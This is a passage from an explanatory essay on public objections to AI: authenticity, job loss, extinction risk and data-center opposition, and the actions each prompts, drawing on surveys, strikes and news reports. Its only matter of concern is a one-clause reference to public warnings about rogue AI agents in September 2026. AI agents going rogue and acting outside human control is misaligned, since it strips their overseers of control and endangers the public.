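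Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms by creating hype and attracting investment to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm. Even if the warnings attracted money, critics would need to show that the money kept anyone from dealing with present harms.

### What each worry moves people to do

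People can act on the authenticity objection on their own by skipping a song, canceling a subscription or using a filter. Some of the creative workers in Kyi and colleagues' study wanted platforms to provide filters and badges for this purpose. Publishers can refuse AI-generated submissions, though not always because they object to machine origin. One writer in the study described a magazine that banned them, and thought small magazines tend to be strict because their few volunteers have little time, so such a ban is at least partly a response to the volume of submissions.

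Filtering out AI-generated content doesn't help an illustrator who has lost a client, so people who worry about jobs need an employer, a court or a legislature to act. Hollywood actors and writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and the American Federation of Musicians is using a lawsuit and contract negotiations. The graduates who booed a speech about AI, perhaps because they were worried about jobs, had no one to bargain with.

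Protests by artists can be hard to classify from the outside. Over 6,000 artists protested when the auction house Christie's sold more than $700,000 of AI-generated art in early 2025. Their complaint was that the models had been trained on copyrighted images without the creators' consent, though the protest could look like a rejection of machine-made art.

People who fear a worldwide catastrophe can't protect themselves from it by changing what they listen to, so they call for pauses in AI development or for safety laws. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger rules on AI, argue that warnings about extinction have not drawn many people into such campaigns. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered children, jobs, inequality, mental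 health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about extinction did worst.

None of the messages was about authenticity, so we don't know how a petition against fake reviews or AI-generated songs would have compared. Choosing a message in a survey is also easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also took place before the public warnings about rogue AI agents in September 2026.

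Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create support for reducing AI's other risks. That could work if the result is a law that slows AI development in general. But a government might respond to a campaign about jobs with retraining grants, which would do nothing to keep a dangerous system under control.

Opposition to the data centers that run AI is different again. Axios reported that developers canceled a record number of planned data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Axios does not break down the opponents' reasons, but lists electricity prices and the environment among the public's complaints about AI. Neighbors could have the same concerns about a data center of the same size that stored bank records. Some opponents may also hope to slow AI down because they fear for their jobs or for humanity. One way to find out is to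 see how many drop their opposition when a company offers to cover the extra electricity costs and use less water.
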